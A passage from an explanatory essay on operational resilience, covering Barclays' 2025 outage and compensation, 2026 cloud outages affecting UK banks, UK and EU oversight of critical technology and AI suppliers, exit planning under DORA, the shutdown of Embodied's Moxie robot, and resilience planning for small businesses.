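Barclays' systems failed on a Friday two months before the final deadline. The bank should already have set its tolerances by then. In a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Barclays (2025) blamed a software fault in its mainframe, the central computer behind its deposits, overdrafts and debit cards. The failure began at about 9:48 a.m., and the app and online banking came back by 1:30 a.m. on Saturday, nearly 16 hours later. Customers had problems again from 8 a.m. until around midday.

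On the Friday, 5% of login attempts failed. Of the customers who did log in, 17% tried to make a payment, and 56% of those who tried failed. An indicator that counted logins would have shown 95% success while more than half of the customers who tried to pay could not. Debit cards and cash machines mostly kept working.

The fault also impaired the fallback by disrupting the automated phone system and the tools staff used to serve customers, just as calls rose to three times their usual number. Callers hung up about five times as often as on a comparable day. Barclays had 1,100 extra employees helping customers by Monday, but the app had already been working again for most of the weekend.

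The outage affected 12% of retail and business customers, a further 1% whom the bank had marked as vulnerable, and 45% of corporate clients, according to a second letter from Barclays UK's chief executive, Maru (2025). Barclays expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million for distress and inconvenience. The bank has more than 13 million digital customers in the UK, so 12% is probably at least 1.5 million people. That would make the average payment less than £5 per person.

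The preparation the rules require may have helped. Barclays' crisis teams practise every year, and the bank notified regulators within two hours and kept branches open. But customers still struggled to get through by phone. Neither letter gives the bank's impact tolerance for payments, so the public cannot tell whether 16 hours exceeded it.

The rules do not set compensation either. MoneyWeek's *Barclays to pay millions in compensation after IT outage chaos* reports the Treasury Committee's finding that nine banks and building societies had at least 158 IT failures, lasting at least 803 hours, between January 2023 and February 2025. The Barclays figures below exclude the January 2025 outage described above, and its compensation figure is Maru's correction of an earlier estimate of up to £5 million.

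| Bank | Incidents | Hours | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 32 | 176 | £232,697 |
| Santander | 32 | 116 | £17,000 |
| Barclays | 33 | 93 | About £102,000 |
| Nationwide | 18 | 70 | £77,452 |

Maru attributes the small sum at Barclays to the short length of the incidents, which led to few complaints. The sum is also small partly because a customer who doesn't complain may get no compensation. After the January outage, Barclays said it would use its own data to find errors and refund some customers automatically.

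### Outages since the deadline

Bank services have continued to fail since March 2025. On 20 October 2026, a Google Cloud data centre in London lost power (Euronews, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks*, 2026). The incident lasted seven hours and 52 minutes (EconoTimes, *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region*, 2026). Most of the digital bank Revolut's services, including card payments and cash withdrawals, became wholly or partly unavailable (The Straits Times, *Google Cloud services face outage in London*, 2026). Customers of Barclays, HSBC and Lloyds also reported problems that day (King, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, 2026), though these problems may not all have had the same cause.

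Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, blames the damage as much on design as on bad luck, and notes that Revolut's competitor Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for such a failure. Lloyds had trouble on other days too. Its group's apps went down one afternoon in August (Faridi, *Lloyds Banking Group Apps Go Offline Again*, 2026), and its online banking failed on 27 November (The News International, *Is Lloyds bank down?*, 2026).

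These outages don't prove that the rules have failed, because a tolerance limits how long a disruption may last and doesn't require firms to prevent every one. If Revolut's tolerance for card payments was two hours, it might well have exceeded that limit, but its customers have no way to find out.

### Who oversees the AI suppliers

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could be one if firms could not quickly switch to others. In November 2026 the committee thought increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and pressure on firms' cash as they spread through payments, trading and investment, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information,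 as Waymo's cars did in the blackout. This concern about markets does little for a customer who can't report a stolen card.

About 100 firms completed a survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of these, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them much autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many banks would therefore struggle to complete the technology row of the stolen-card map.

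Since 13 July 2026, regulators have also been able to directly supervise some suppliers as critical third parties, meaning companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses these companies, and regulators can then gather information from them and enforce resilience rules (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). The Treasury began with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and in November added five companies, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

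Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated companies. A bank that rents Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on a designated company, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system. The Treasury's announcement names the companies but not those services. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Google failure came three months after the company's designation, so oversight had had little time to change anything.

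### Leaving a supplier under EU law

The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. EU authorities have designated 19 technology companies as critical, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

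DORA is more explicit than the UK's tolerance rules about how a bank leaves a supplier. Under DORA, a financial firm must have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service, which would include a model that starts giving worse answers. The firm must document and test its exit plans, identify alternatives and work out how to move its data. Its contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. The PRA also expects UK banks to plan exits from important outsourcing, but sets this out in separate supervisory guidance.

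A bank uses a standby model to get through an outage and an exit plan to replace a model permanently. The bank in the stolen-card example needs its standby within 80 minutes. If the supplier retires the model for good, the bank may have months to replace it, but it needs its instructions, test conversations and records in a form that another supplier can use. The bank also can't rely on a transition period if the supplier goes bankrupt, because the supplier may have no money to keep its servers running.

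### Moxie

The buyers of Moxie had neither an impact tolerance nor an exit plan. Moxie was a robot for children, made by the Californian company Embodied and sold for about $800. It talked and played games with them and helped them practise social skills. The robot sent what it heard to language models on remote servers, so it could not hold a conversation without them.

In December 2024 Embodied told owners that an investor had withdrawn, that the company was closing and that their robots would soon stop working. It could not say exactly when or promise refunds, even to recent buyers. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children. Families stood to lose an expensive toy that some children talked to every day as a companion.

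Later that month the company announced a partial solution called OpenMoxie, free software that let an owner run a replacement server on a home computer. Former members of its technical staff worked on it. Owners had to install an update on the robot while Embodied's own servers were still running, so families who missed the news could lose the chance to use OpenMoxie. The replacement also required some technical skill and an account with an outside AI supplier such as OpenAI, so the robot still depended on another company's model.

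An impact tolerance would have done little for these families, because it limits a disruption that somebody intends to end. They needed notice, money to keep the servers on for a while and software they could run themselves. If the servers cost $5 a month for each robot, setting aside three months' costs at the time of sale would have taken $15 of the $800 price. The money would have to be out of reach of the company's other creditors, or it could be lost if the company went bankrupt.

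### Smaller companies and less essential services

The UK regulators impose tolerances on only some financial firms. The FCA's *Operational resilience: insights and observations for firms* lists banks, building societies, insurers, the largest investment firms, stock exchanges, and payment and e-money firms, among others. Many small financial advisers fall outside the rules. The PRA describes its aim as a "proportionate minimum standard". Mapping five kinds of resources and writing a self-assessment would be out of proportion for a florist whose agent takes bouquet orders, because customers can buy flowers elsewhere if the agent fails for a day.

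Size is a poor guide to harm, though. A two-day outage of a small pharmacy's repeat-prescription agent can hurt a patient more than a week-long outage of a large streaming company's agent can. The pharmacist could get most of the benefit of the UK method in an afternoon by deciding how long patients can safely wait, writing down who would take their requests by phone, and switching the agent off for an hour to test the phone arrangement.

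Extending the full regime to shops and pharmacies would be harder, because the regime depends on supervisors who can read a bank's self-assessment and challenge a tolerance that is too long, and most businesses have no such supervisor. A tolerance that a business sets for itself and keeps private would help its customers very little. If a pharmacy published its tolerance on its website, patients would at least know when to stop waiting and go to another pharmacy.
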